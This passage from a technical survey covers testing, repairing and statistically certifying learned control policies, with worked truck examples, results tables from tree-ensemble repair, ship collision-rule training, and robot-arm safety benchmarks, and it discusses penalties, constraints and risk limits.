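4. Repeat until no new faults appear, then try to verify the policy. If the verifier returns a failing run, go back to step 2 with that run.

Step 3 leaves the questions in the trees unchanged and adjusts only the scores in the leaves. It looks for the new scores that

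minimise the sum of |new score − old score| over all leaves and actions,

subject to the condition that, in each faulty state, some other action has a higher total than the faulty one. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they are yes-or-no variables that select which action overtakes the faulty one.

Suppose two trees control the truck. At (7, 3), the first tree reaches its leaf for positions 7 to 9, and the second reaches its leaf for speeds above 1:

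| Leaf | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Position 7 to 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Speed above 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The smallest repair changes the scores by just over 0.2 in total, for example by lowering the first "hold" score from 0.6 to slightly below 0.4. The truck now brakes at (7, 3). It also brakes at (9, 2), which reaches the same two leaves, so the repair fixes a mistake that the tester hasn't yet found. But the first leaf also affects a truck at (8, 1). If the total score for "hold" was less than 0.2 above the score for "brake" there, the truck will now brake and stop short of cell 10, where it was supposed to deliver.

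The repair rules out the faulty action without requiring a safe one. At (7, 3), the new policy could accelerate instead, which is another fault. A later round can rule out accelerating too, leaving only braking.

No scores can satisfy all the conditions when two faulty states need different actions but reach the same leaf in every tree, because the policy must act identically in both. In that case, the method adds a tree that separates the two states, with all its scores initially zero, and solves the program again.

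A neural network can't be repaired as simply, because changing any of its weights can affect its decision in any state. The results below therefore apply to tree ensembles and don't show that the same loop would work on the networks the ensembles imitate.

### When the loop must end in a safe policy

Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a safe policy, given unlimited time and memory, under these conditions:

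- There are finitely many states.
- Every starting state is safe, which means that a safe policy exists.
- The fuzzer has some chance of producing every possible run.
- The fault analysis finds every fault on a run.
- The repair step can fix any set of faults.
- The verifier always reaches a correct verdict.

The proof relies on the fact that a failing run from a safe state must contain a fault, so the loop can find another fault as long as the policy is unsafe. Each repair permanently rules out at least one more action in some state. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the loop can make only finitely many repairs.

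If some starting states are unsafe, the verifier may return a failing run that never enters a safe state. That run has no fault to repair, so the verifier could keep returning it.

### Results on 13 domains

Cascioli and colleagues searched for faults from 10,000 starting states and evaluated the repaired policies on 10,000 others. For five tasks with too few starting states, they used the same states for both. The table gives some of the results, in percent. "Single states" is a simpler repair that changes the policy only in the exact states where the search found faults.

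| Task | Unsafe starts: original | Unsafe starts: single states | Unsafe starts: new scores | Goal reached: original | Goal reached: new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way truck, large | 100 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 98.8 |
| One-way truck, large, icy, can park | 99.9 | 99.7 | 21.1 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| One-way truck, small, icy, cannot park | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88.2 | 90.9 |
| Two-way truck, small, icy | 100 | 99.2 | 0 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
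| Airbus unloading, medium | 100 | 100 | 0 | 69.4 | 100 |
| Following a car | 22.4 | 22.4 | 0 | 77.6 | 100 |
| Transport | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, version CI | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Blocksworld, version CA | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 91.8 | 37.3 |

The share of unsafe starts fell on every task that the loop finished, except the icy one-way line without parking, where no safe policy exists. Separate verification tools proved six of the final policies safe. For the others, a result of 0% means only that none of the sampled states led to a failure.

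Goal-reaching often improved after repair, because a run that fails never reaches the goal. Cascioli and colleagues name Blocksworld, where the repairs made the policy loop, as the only exception, but their table also shows a smaller drop for the two-way truck on ice. On several tasks, including Transport, the original policy never reached its goal, so we can't tell from them whether a repair harms goal-reaching.

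Most of the safety gains came from the repair's effect on untested states. The "single states" repair used exactly the same faults, so the difference between the two columns comes from the effect of the new scores on other states. On the large one-way line, the loop found 11,349 faults. Correcting only those states hardly helped, while changing the scores removed almost all of the unsafe starts. But in Blocksworld CA, this effect on other states also reduced goal-reaching from 91.8% to 37.3%. With the "single states" repair, goal-reaching was 92.7%, but most of the unsafe starts remained.

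Fuzzing found nearly all of the faults. Adding the verifier changed the share of unsafe starts on only one task, the small two-way line on ice, where it fell from 29.3% to 0. Calculating the new scores took at most a few seconds on most tasks. The exception was the Airbus task, which took 45 hours on the medium version and timed out on the largest.

### Local repairs with a proof

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the verifier to locate the decision that needs to change. It works on controllers that divide a continuous state space into finitely many cells and take one action in each cell. The verifier calculates which states the system could reach at each step. If any of these states violate the safety requirement, ReachECO searches for a different action shortly before the violation. If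 no action helps, it goes back one more step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer.

Repairs for two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO searches for actions that satisfy all the repairs together. It leaves the controller's actions in all other cells unchanged. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always terminates and that the controllers it certifies are safe, although it can stop without an answer. ReachECO repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and driving a car.

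This approach uses proof to cover untested states, whereas Cascioli and colleagues relied on the repair spreading to them. It also works on continuous states, where their verifiers ran out of memory. But the proof covers only the starting states included in the analysis, and only a fixed number of steps unless the verifier can show that the system stays safe forever. It also needs a sound model of the system's motion and a controller with this special structure.

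### Retraining on failures

The usual way to repair an ordinary neural network is to train it more on the situations where it failed. Kresse and colleagues object that retraining changes the policy globally and can introduce new failures.

Results from Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, support this concern. Their method first finds failing runs by Bayesian optimisation. It then trains a temporary policy from states shortly before each violation, with a penalty for violating the requirement. Finally, it adjusts the original network towards the temporary policy's actions on those runs. The table compares the number of failures that the search found in each refined policy with the number it found in policies trained from scratch:

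| Task | Penalty for violations | Failing runs only | Original and failing runs | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Policies trained only on failing runs lost some of the original policy's good behaviour and failed in new situations. Training on both kinds of run worked better but took much longer. For the walker, it took 8 million steps, compared with 2.8 million for the temporary policy and another 20,000 for the adjustment. The results on a fourth task, which involved a pendulum, are unclear because the paper's text reports no failures for the refined policy, while its table lists 89.

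The method doesn't test whether the states before a violation are safe. If the temporary policy started at (10, 3), one step before the truck's failure, it could never learn to stop in time. It would have to start at (7, 3) or earlier, and a fault analysis could supply that state. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta also acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee and can't handle temporal requirements. Since they looked for remaining failures with the same search and ranges of conditions, their results provide little evidence about failures elsewhere.

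A failing run doesn't show what the policy should have done. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* uses fuzzing to generate examples of safe behaviour in the situations where the policy failed, then trains the policy on those examples.

### Ships trained to follow collision rules

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) includes failures in training from the beginning, using requirements written in signal temporal logic. A ship has to reach a goal on the open sea while following the international rules for avoiding collisions. When it has to give way and an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, it must change course by 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course at some point within 150 seconds.

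In each round of training, a search controls another ship and tries to make the trained ship break these rules. A ship that never meets another satisfies them trivially, so the search first looks for an encounter and then for a violation. Training samples scenarios at random from the latest 1,024 that the search has produced.

Müller and colleagues don't check whether each violation was avoidable, but they exclude some obvious unavoidable cases. They require the other ship to follow its own rules, and they include only one other ship because several could easily put the trained ship in a position where the rules conflict.

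They compared ordinary training on random scenarios with three versions of their method, which differ only in the search algorithm. The table shows the results on new random scenarios and on scenarios from the searches, in percent:

| Measure | Random: ordinary training | Random: falsification | Searches: ordinary training | Searches: falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with an encounter | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 | 66.1 | 47.1–49.8 |
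| Rules followed in encounters | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |
| Rules followed overall | 95.7 | 96.3–96.6 | 57.6 | 86.7–86.8 |

The improvement on random scenarios is better evidence that the training carried over to new situations than the results on scenarios from the searches. Ordinary training used random scenarios, and Müller and colleagues tuned its settings for them. The scenarios from the searches favour the other policies because those policies trained on similar ones.

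However, training with falsification reduced the share of all random scenarios with a violation only from 4.3% to about 3.5%, partly because the ships trained this way got into more encounters. The share in which the ship reached its goal fell from 75.1% to about 45%. On the scenarios from the searches, where violations were far more common, each policy reached the goal in only 26% to 31% of cases.

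Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal. The repaired tree ensembles, by contrast, mostly kept their goal-reaching rates. The different tasks may explain this, but those repairs also changed the scores as little as possible, while nothing in the ships' training kept the new policy close to the old one.

### Bug states as starting points for training

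A milder approach is to keep training in ordinary situations and add some known bug states. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), Eniser, Lin and colleagues regularly test the policy during training by comparing its rewards in a situation and in an easier version of it. If the policy does worse in the easier version in every repetition, they add that state to the possible starting points.

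The next training run begins in one of these states with probability

p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average relative change in reward from one recent run to the next, and α is a constant, usually 0.5. If rewards change by 20% on average, p is 0.4. When training is less stable, p falls, so the policy spends more time on ordinary starting states.

Training on bug states clearly reduced their number in two of six domains, a lunar lander and a motorway, compared with ordinary training at similar levels of reward. It helped slightly in two others and gave mixed results in the last two, one of which was a two-legged walker. It also produced slightly fewer high-reward policies. Eniser and colleagues suggest that, in hard domains, a policy trained on bug states can quickly lose the ability to solve the task from ordinary starting states. When there are only a few bug states, the policy may overfit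 to them.

### Choosing a better version of the policy

Training produces many intermediate versions of a policy, so a developer can also use test results to choose among them instead of repairing one. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing from 240 versions of a planning network. The usual method stops once the policy has solved all its training tasks for 20 rounds in a row. Another method chooses the version that solves the most tasks in a separate validation set. A third combines the number of validation tasks solved with the results of testing more states from those tasks.

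Both methods that used validation tasks did much better than the usual one. In Ferry, a domain about transporting cars by boat, their chosen policies solved all 63 final test tasks, compared with an average of 38.5 for the usual method. Adding the test results made little difference to the number of solved tasks, and in Spanner it reduced the number from 81.8 to 73.0 out of 84, but it often led to policies with fewer bugs. In Miconic, a domain about lifts, 47.5% of states were confirmed as bugs, compared with 66.7% when the choice depended only on solved validation tasks.

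Eisenhut and colleagues also used the test results during training to decide which version of the policy to train further. This sometimes helped when they trained for 40 rounds, but rarely when they trained for 240. Favoring the best-scoring versions can mean abandoning one that would have improved later, and can overfit the policy to the validation tasks.

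## Must-have properties and optimisation objectives

Some repairs make a policy safer but worse at reaching its goal, as happened with the ships that learned collision rules. Whether such a repair is an improvement depends on how many failed deliveries are acceptable to avoid one crash. A reward function sets that number, because its developer had to choose how many points to deduct for a crash. A failure formula doesn't include this trade-off, so a tester who uses one has decided that no number of deliveries makes up for a crash.

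### Testing a policy on something it did not learn

If the testing objective is the same as the learning objective, the test shows whether training achieved its aim. Steinmetz and colleagues argue that it often makes sense for the two to differ. For example, a car's policy learns to balance goals such as arriving quickly and avoiding collisions, but avoiding collisions is a must-have. Travel time may be harder to test, and nobody can expect a learned policy to be optimal on it.

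Suppose the fastest possible trip takes 20 minutes and the policy takes 20 minutes and 10 seconds. If travel time is the testing objective, the starting state is a bug state. Most other states probably are too, so the tester ends up with a long list of bugs that nobody would fix. Using cost as the testing objective had a similar effect in Gripper.

A must-have property can concern something other than safety. Steinmetz and colleagues treat reaching the goal at all as a must-have that can substitute for reaching it efficiently. A tester can also turn a quantity into a must-have by setting a limit, such as "the trip takes at most 30 minutes".

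A policy that breaks the safety rule in a test is at fault even if nobody trained it to obey that rule, because a pedestrian is just as badly hurt whatever the reward function contained. A developer can fairly cite the missing rule to defend the training algorithm, which optimised what it was given.

### The ideal, the reward and the test

Cascioli and colleagues separate three objectives for the same policy. Ideally, the user wants the best of the safe policies, for example the one most likely to reach the goal. Nobody can compute that policy for large tasks, so developers use reinforcement learning with a reward that adds points for reaching the goal and subtracts points for failing. The third objective, used for testing and repair, is safety alone.

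The table shows all three applied to a truck. Policy A drives fast, policy B drives carefully and policy C never leaves the depot. The learning objective is the reward minus the product of the crash probability and the penalty.

| Policy | Reward without penalty | Crashes | Ideal objective | Learning objective, penalty 20 | Learning objective, penalty 100 | Safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
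| A | 10 | 2% | not allowed | 9.6 | 8 | fails |
| B | 9 | 0% | best | 9 | 9 | passes |
| C | 0 | 0% | allowed | 0 | 0 | passes |

With a penalty of 20, training favours policy A, which the ideal objective doesn't allow, and the safety test detects this. As long as a safe policy exists, any policy that fails the test is not optimal under the ideal objective, so Cascioli and colleagues conclude that every fault must be fixed. An optimal policy would choose a different action in the state where the fault occurs.

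The safety test is also much simpler than the ideal objective. It needs no probabilities, and the searches described earlier can usually decide within a second whether a state is safe. But the test doesn't distinguish policy B from policy C, so a tester who wants to know whether the truck delivers anything has to test that separately.

### How large a penalty must be

Policy A has a value of 10 − 0.02P under a penalty of P, and policy B has a value of 9. Policy B therefore has the higher value only if P is greater than 50.

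Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, which raises this threshold. With a discount factor of 0.95, anything that happens one step later counts 0.95 times as much. If the crash comes 50 steps later, its penalty shrinks by a factor of 0.95^50, or about 0.077, and P has to exceed

1 / (0.02 × 0.077) ≈ 650.

A developer who picked 100 as a suitably large number would get policy B if crashes were immediate and policy A if they came 50 steps later.

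The penalty also has to be larger when crashes are rare. If another policy earns 9.5 and crashes once in 10,000 trips, the penalty has to exceed 5,000 before policy B scores higher, even without discounting. A constraint that forbids crashes excludes this policy whatever it earns and however rarely it crashes.

In deterministic environments, a large enough penalty can do the work of a constraint. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large it must be. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. After that, the policy receives −C at every step forever. The best that an unsafe action can achieve is the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by the penalty. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, forever. With discount factor γ, the safe action is better whenever

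(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ),

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the penalty C must exceed 0.67 when failure follows within 10 steps, 12 when it follows within 50, and 168 when it follows within 100. A truck with a long stopping distance therefore needs a larger penalty than one that can stop at once.

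*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, for deterministic systems, there is always a finite penalty above which the optimal policy is the best of the safe policies. But the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and a very large one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems during training.

These proofs concern the optimal policy for a reward, which training may not find. For learned models of the environment, Thomas and colleagues' proof assumes the worst outcome that the model allows, but their algorithm averages over several models because assuming the worst made the policy too cautious to explore. The proof therefore doesn't cover the version they tested. On four simulated robots, that version earned similar rewards to several other safe-learning methods with far fewer violations.

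*ROSARL* (2023) derives the penalty from properties of the environment, so it need not be guessed. It estimates this penalty during training and proves that the resulting behaviour minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This objective is strict, because even the slightest reduction in risk then outweighs any loss of reward.

### Constraints, priorities and risk limits

The alternatives to a fixed penalty differ most when no policy is free of risk. Suppose the truck is already moving when it reaches an icy road. Policy A now earns 10 and crashes on 5% of trips, and policy B earns 8 and crashes on 0.5%. Policy D crawls along, earns 2 and crashes on 0.4%. The table shows which policy each rule selects, ignoring discounting:

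| Rule | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | A | A |
| Penalty of 100 | B | B |
| Penalty of 10,000 | B | D |
| No crashes allowed | B | none |
| Lowest crash probability first, then reward | B | D |
| Crash probability at most 1%, then highest reward | B | B |

**Constrained optimisation** maximises the reward subject to a limit on the expected cost of failures. Lagrangian relaxation, a common algorithm for this, still uses a penalty, but raises it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. The developer chooses an acceptable cost instead of deciding how much reward a failure is worth.

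Suppose the limit on the dry road is one crash per 100 trips. Policy A is best when the penalty is below 50, and policy B is best when it is above 50. Neither policy crashes on exactly 1% of trips, so the algorithm can keep switching between them. If the developer stops it while it is on policy A, the truck crashes twice as often as the limit allows. The best solution uses A for half the trips and B for the other half, which earns 9.5 and meets the limit exactly.

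A limit on expected cost also doesn't control how failures are distributed. An average of 0.02 collisions per trip could mean one collision on every fiftieth trip or ten on every five-hundredth. Constrained algorithms don't always beat simple penalties either. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods did better and still met the constraints.

A strict priority order first minimises the probability of failure and uses the reward only to break ties. It always selects a policy, even where a ban on crashes would rule out every policy. Its weakness is that a tiny difference in the probability of failure can decide the choice. On the icy road, it gives up three-quarters of policy B's reward to lower the crash probability by a tenth of a percentage point. If the tester estimated the two probabilities from 1,000 runs each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

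A limit on the probability of failure avoids this, because all policies within the limit count as equally safe. But the limit has to apply to the right unit, such as a trip or a year. A truck with a 0.1% chance of crashing on each trip has a 63% chance of at least one crash in 1,000 independent trips. If it makes that many trips a year, a fleet operator who wants to keep its yearly risk at 1% needs a limit of about 0.001% per trip.

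### Rewards built from temporal logic

Developers can also derive the reward from a temporal-logic formula, so that training and testing use the same specification. This only partly removes the difference between the two objectives.

The translation can go wrong. Manganaris and colleagues describe an early method that built rewards from Rabin automata, which can represent any formula about infinite runs. Maximising the reward was supposed to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Researchers later proved that for some environments and formulas, no reward of this kind leads to an optimal policy, so the field turned to a restricted type of automaton that doesn't have this problem.

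A correct reward can still be too sparse to learn from. If a monitor gives a reward of 1 when a run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, a policy that has never succeeded gets the same reward for every attempt, however close it came. Adalat and Belardinelli compared such monitors with ones that measure the degree of satisfaction. The graded rewards did at least as well, and in some environments they led to better task completion or faster learning.

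*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) shows how training on a logically correct formula can still produce a poor policy. For example, an agent has to pass through a middle region to reach a goal, but part of that region is a trap it can't escape. The formula rewards reaching any part of the region, including the trap. The paper's tool, AutoSpec, analyses failed runs and narrows the region to exclude the trap. It can also add intermediate destinations or alternative routes.

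Every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original. But a run that misses one of AutoSpec's added waypoints may still satisfy the original, so a tester should keep using the original formula. The learned policy may also produce runs that violate the refined formula, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

A more basic problem arises when one formula contains both the goal and the must-have, as in "reach the depot and never crash". A policy that reaches the depot on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% satisfies this formula with probability 0.9. A policy that never crashes but reaches the depot on only 85% of trips satisfies it with probability 0.85. Maximising the probability of satisfaction therefore selects the policy that crashes, because a crash and a missed delivery violate the formula equally.

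Using separate formulas means that someone must again decide how to trade them off against each other. In Adalat and Belardinelli's framework, the developer chooses a numerical weight for each formula and a fixed penalty that follows a safety violation. If the penalty is zero, a policy that violates safety on the last step of a run loses almost no reward, since it keeps the reward from all earlier steps.

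### Task success and safety in robot tests

Testers need separate safety requirements because a policy can complete its task unsafely. Recent tests of robot arms give a good idea of how often this happens. The policies tested are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and related types of network. Most benchmarks judge them by whether they complete the task.

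In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) checked seven policies against temporal-logic rules for finite runs. One rule requires a robot holding an object to keep a stable grasp until it releases the object. Another forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching a clean bowl until something has been sanitised. A check of the final state would miss violations of both rules. For example, the bowl looks the same whether or not the gripper touched raw food first.

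Each policy ran 50 times on each task. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 29% to 42% of runs broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. On the simpler tabletop tasks of LIBERO, the range was 3% to 27%. Some violations occurred in successful runs. Violations were more common on longer tasks, occurring in 12% of runs on the shortest kitchen tasks and 60% on the longest.

A robot that hardly moves breaks few rules, so these percentages could make a useless policy look safe. Huang and colleagues therefore also count triggered events, the occasions on which a rule applies. Picking up a cup triggers the grasp rule, for example. Dividing violations by triggered events shows how often the robot breaks a rule when it applies.

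By this measure, more successful policies were also safer on LIBERO, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. On RoboCasa365 the correlation was +0.66, which would suggest the opposite, but it comes from only five policies and isn't statistically significant. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that the most capable policies are often the least safe.

Across three ways of training the same model, GR00T N1.5, the success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while safety-rule violations stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 per triggered event. The model got better at holding objects but worse at getting food and liquids into the right container, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

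Adding safety instructions to the robot's prompt didn't solve the problem either. In a separate exploratory test by Huang and colleagues, a short instruction reduced success from 43.9% to 26.4%, but reduced the share of runs with a violation only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A longer list of safety rules reduced success to 6.9% and the share of runs with a violation to 65.1%.

All these results depend on the monitor's accuracy. When the researchers ran it on demonstrations in which people controlled the robot remotely, it flagged 81 violations. A reviewer agreed with all 81, and also agreed with the monitor on 19 cases it had passed. This is good evidence against false alarms, but 19 cases are too few to show how often the monitor misses a violation.

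The demonstrations also help show whether the violations were avoidable, which the monitor doesn't check. On RoboCasa365, people broke 0.73% of the applicable rules and the policies broke 6.6%, so most of the policies' violations were probably avoidable, although the demonstrations include only successful runs. Some violations were built into the tasks. Huang and colleagues treat contamination as a feature of the benchmark because the tasks script it. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another robot benchmark, handles one such case by not counting violations that exist before the robot has touched anything.

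Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used signal temporal logic in *SafeVLA-Bench* and found a wider gap between success and safety. Fifteen policies succeeded on more than 90% of LIBERO runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a rule. Success on LIBERO also predicted safety less well than it did for Huang and colleagues. GR00T N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA, but 72.0% of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA.

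The two studies probably disagree about LIBERO partly because they use different safety thresholds. Fan and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the robot moves a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres or a contact force exceeds 200 newtons even briefly. Huang and colleagues tolerate forbidden contact for up to a second. The exact percentages therefore depend as much on the thresholds as on the robots. Fan and colleagues add a severity score because a force of 201 newtons and one of 500 newtons break the same rule.

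Huang and colleagues found 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event in failed runs as in successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) similarly reports that weaker models fail more dangerously. A low success rate therefore does not indicate that a robot is being careful.

Adding safety to the learning objective can make a policy safer without ensuring that it meets a must-have property. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 further, using their safety labels to indicate which runs were preferable. The share of safe runs on one group of LIBERO tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, but almost one run in ten was still unsafe.

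### When nobody can guarantee safety

The argument that every fault must be fixed assumed that a safe policy exists. It also holds under the weaker requirement that Cascioli and colleagues suggest for icy roads, that a policy be safe wherever safety is possible, because a fault is always a decision made in a safe state.

The weaker requirement doesn't constrain the policy in the unsafe states, so testers need a second objective, such as robustness, if they care how badly a policy fails there. Manganaris and colleagues describe training methods that take this approach and minimise the violation when a policy can't satisfy the formula.

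Unavoidable failures also make it harder to prove that a policy has no faults. If a safe policy exists, a verifier can prove this by showing that no run fails. If some failures are unavoidable, every policy has failing runs, so this method doesn't work. Cascioli and colleagues call it an open question how to prove the absence of faults effectively in this case.

### When the goal requires some risk

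Cascioli and colleagues also raise a harder objection. A person who crosses a road might be hit by a meteorite. If the model of the environment includes meteorites and staying indoors is completely safe, then stepping outside is a fault, and repairing it would produce someone who never crosses a road.

Testers can solve this example by leaving meteorites out of the model, and they make such omissions all the time. But each omission relies on an unstated risk limit. A tester who drops every event with a probability below one in a million may drop 10,000 different events, which together could have a probability of almost 1%.

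It is more honest to state an explicit limit on the probability of failure. If the limit is one in a million and the crossing carries a risk of one in a billion, the person may cross. The repair method of Cascioli and colleagues would work unchanged with such a limit, but finding the faults and verifying the result would be harder. The tester also needs to know the probabilities, which the worst-case test was designed not to require.

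Even with a limit on risk, safety differs from an ordinary optimisation objective. The policy may take more risk to go faster, but no gain in speed justifies exceeding the limit. If risk is only penalised, a sufficiently valuable delivery can justify any amount of it.

### When two must-haves conflict

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. The car can stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian, or swerve across a solid line. If the tester checks "never hit a pedestrian" and "never cross a solid line" separately, every policy has a bug, because staying in the lane avoidably violates the first rule and swerving avoidably violates the second.

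Joining the rules with "and" doesn't help because, as with crashes and red lights on ice, nothing would then count as a bug in this state, not even hitting the pedestrian.

The tester can get sensible results by ranking the pedestrian rule first and judging the policy on the second rule only against alternatives that do as well on the first. Hitting the pedestrian is then a bug, but swerving to avoid them is not. Swerving on an empty road is still a bug, because another policy could have kept both rules. Qin and colleagues ranked constraints in a similar way to keep their adversary from cheating. Manganaris and colleagues describe a planning method for driving that takes a ranked list of formulas and learns from experts how strictly to follow each one.

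When properties are ranked by strict priority, even a tiny increase in the probability of satisfying a higher-ranked property outweighs any loss in a lower-ranked one. If avoiding crashes ranks above stopping at red lights, the car must run a red light whenever this makes a crash even slightly less likely. A limit on the crash probability prevents this, because among policies that meet the limit, the best is the one most likely to stop at red lights.

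Other conflicts disappear when the tester writes a better formula. Fan and colleagues require a robot to keep a held object within 15 degrees of upright, but a robot can't put a bottle into a wine rack without tilting it. They switch the rule off for the whole wine-rack task, which also allows the robot to tip the bottle on the way to the rack. "The bottle stays upright until it reaches the rack" would allow only the necessary tilt. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's more detailed force rule for the stove task worked the same way and cut π0.5's violation count from 47 to 12 in 50 successful runs.

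A conflict can also result from an earlier mistake. If the car had slowed down near the crossing, it could have stopped in its lane when the pedestrian appeared. Some policy could have kept both rules from that earlier state, so the tester should first look for a fault under the combined formula. The decision not to slow down is that fault, even if swerving was the right choice a second later.

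## What a passed test shows

A failing run proves that a policy can violate its specification, but a policy with this flaw may still pass some runs by chance. Each additional passing run makes chance a less likely explanation, and testers can calculate by how much.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs. The probability that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and N = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For N clean runs and confidence 1 − δ, the bound is

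p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use bounds of this kind to decide whether a customer should accept a policy that the supplier delivers as a sealed program. Their method also allows for some failures. The table shows how many runs it takes to establish, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%:

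| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The bound no longer holds if the tester keeps running new batches until one has no failures. A policy that fails in 1% of its runs has a 4.9% chance of passing a single batch of 300, but a 63% chance of passing at least one of 20 batches. Testing under many conditions causes a similar problem. If a tester calculates nine independent bounds with 90% confidence each, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 61%. GS and colleagues tested nine noise settings per policy, so they allowed each bound a ninth of the total error probability.

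A bound also applies only to the distribution of situations that the tester sampled. One tested policy, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, failed in 0.8% of 10,000 runs. With 5% uniform random noise in its observations, it failed in 91% of runs. All of these were failures to complete the task, and no run broke the safety limit. The earlier 10,000 runs were still valid evidence, but only about a robot with perfect sensors.

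### Searches that find nothing

The formula for clean runs doesn't apply to an adversarial search, because the search chooses each test based on earlier results, so its tests are neither independent nor typical of normal use. A thousand clean tests around one near miss provide little evidence about the rest of the input space. For example, no tool in the 2026 falsification competition found a pressure violation in the steam condenser, although an earlier tool had already shown that one exists.

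Random testing can bound how often randomly drawn inputs break a rule, but real inputs may break it more often. In the same competition, random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations of the rule that a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. This shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.02% of randomly drawn driving inputs break the rule. But holding the throttle fully open breaks it, and a real driver is much more likely to do that than a random generator.

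Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain what a tester needs to get from chosen scenarios to an overall failure rate. The tester has to know how often each type of scenario occurs in operation and weight the results accordingly:

overall failure rate = sum over scenario types of (share of operation × failure rate within the type).

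Suppose a car fails in 0.1% of dry-road scenarios and 2% of wet-road scenarios, and 10% of its driving is on wet roads. Weighting each rate by its share of driving gives an overall failure rate of 0.29%. A tester who ran equal numbers of both and counted failures without weighting them would estimate 1.05%. The samples within each type also have to be representative, or the tester has to correct for how they were chosen. An optimising search usually provides no such correction.

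A search isn't always better than random sampling, even for finding and fixing mistakes. Suppose one mistake causes failures in a share q of normal operation, and each test from a search reveals it with probability d. If the developer fixes the mistake once a test reveals it, the expected failure rate after t tests is q(1 − q)^t with random sampling and q(1 − d)^t with the search. The search is better only if d is greater than q. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A search that finds many such faults makes the system hardly any safer.

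### Rules that never applied

A policy can pass every run because the rule under test never applied. Bacchiani illustrates this with FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula has three parts:

- eventually goal
- always not hole
- always, if act, then eventually reset

"Act" and "reset" each mean that the agent is on a particular kind of square. One path crosses an "act" square and later a "reset" square, so it follows the third rule as its author presumably intended. Another path avoids "act" squares altogether. Both reach the goal in eight moves, earn the same reward and satisfy the formula, but the second doesn't show whether the policy would reset when it had to.

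If a policy passes 300 runs but a rule applied in only 3 of them, only those 3 runs help estimate how often the policy fails when the rule applies. The 95% upper confidence bound on that failure rate is 63%, compared with 1% if the rule had applied in all 300 runs.

To detect the problem, Bacchiani's audit makes the formula stricter by treating "reset" as impossible. The third part then becomes "always not act". If a successful run still satisfies the stricter formula, the reset requirement did no work on that run. The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs for which this is true:

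V = 1 − P(the run violates the stricter formula, given that it satisfies the original).

A policy that always avoids "act" scores 1, and one that always visits "act" and then "reset" scores 0. The score is undefined for a policy that never succeeds.

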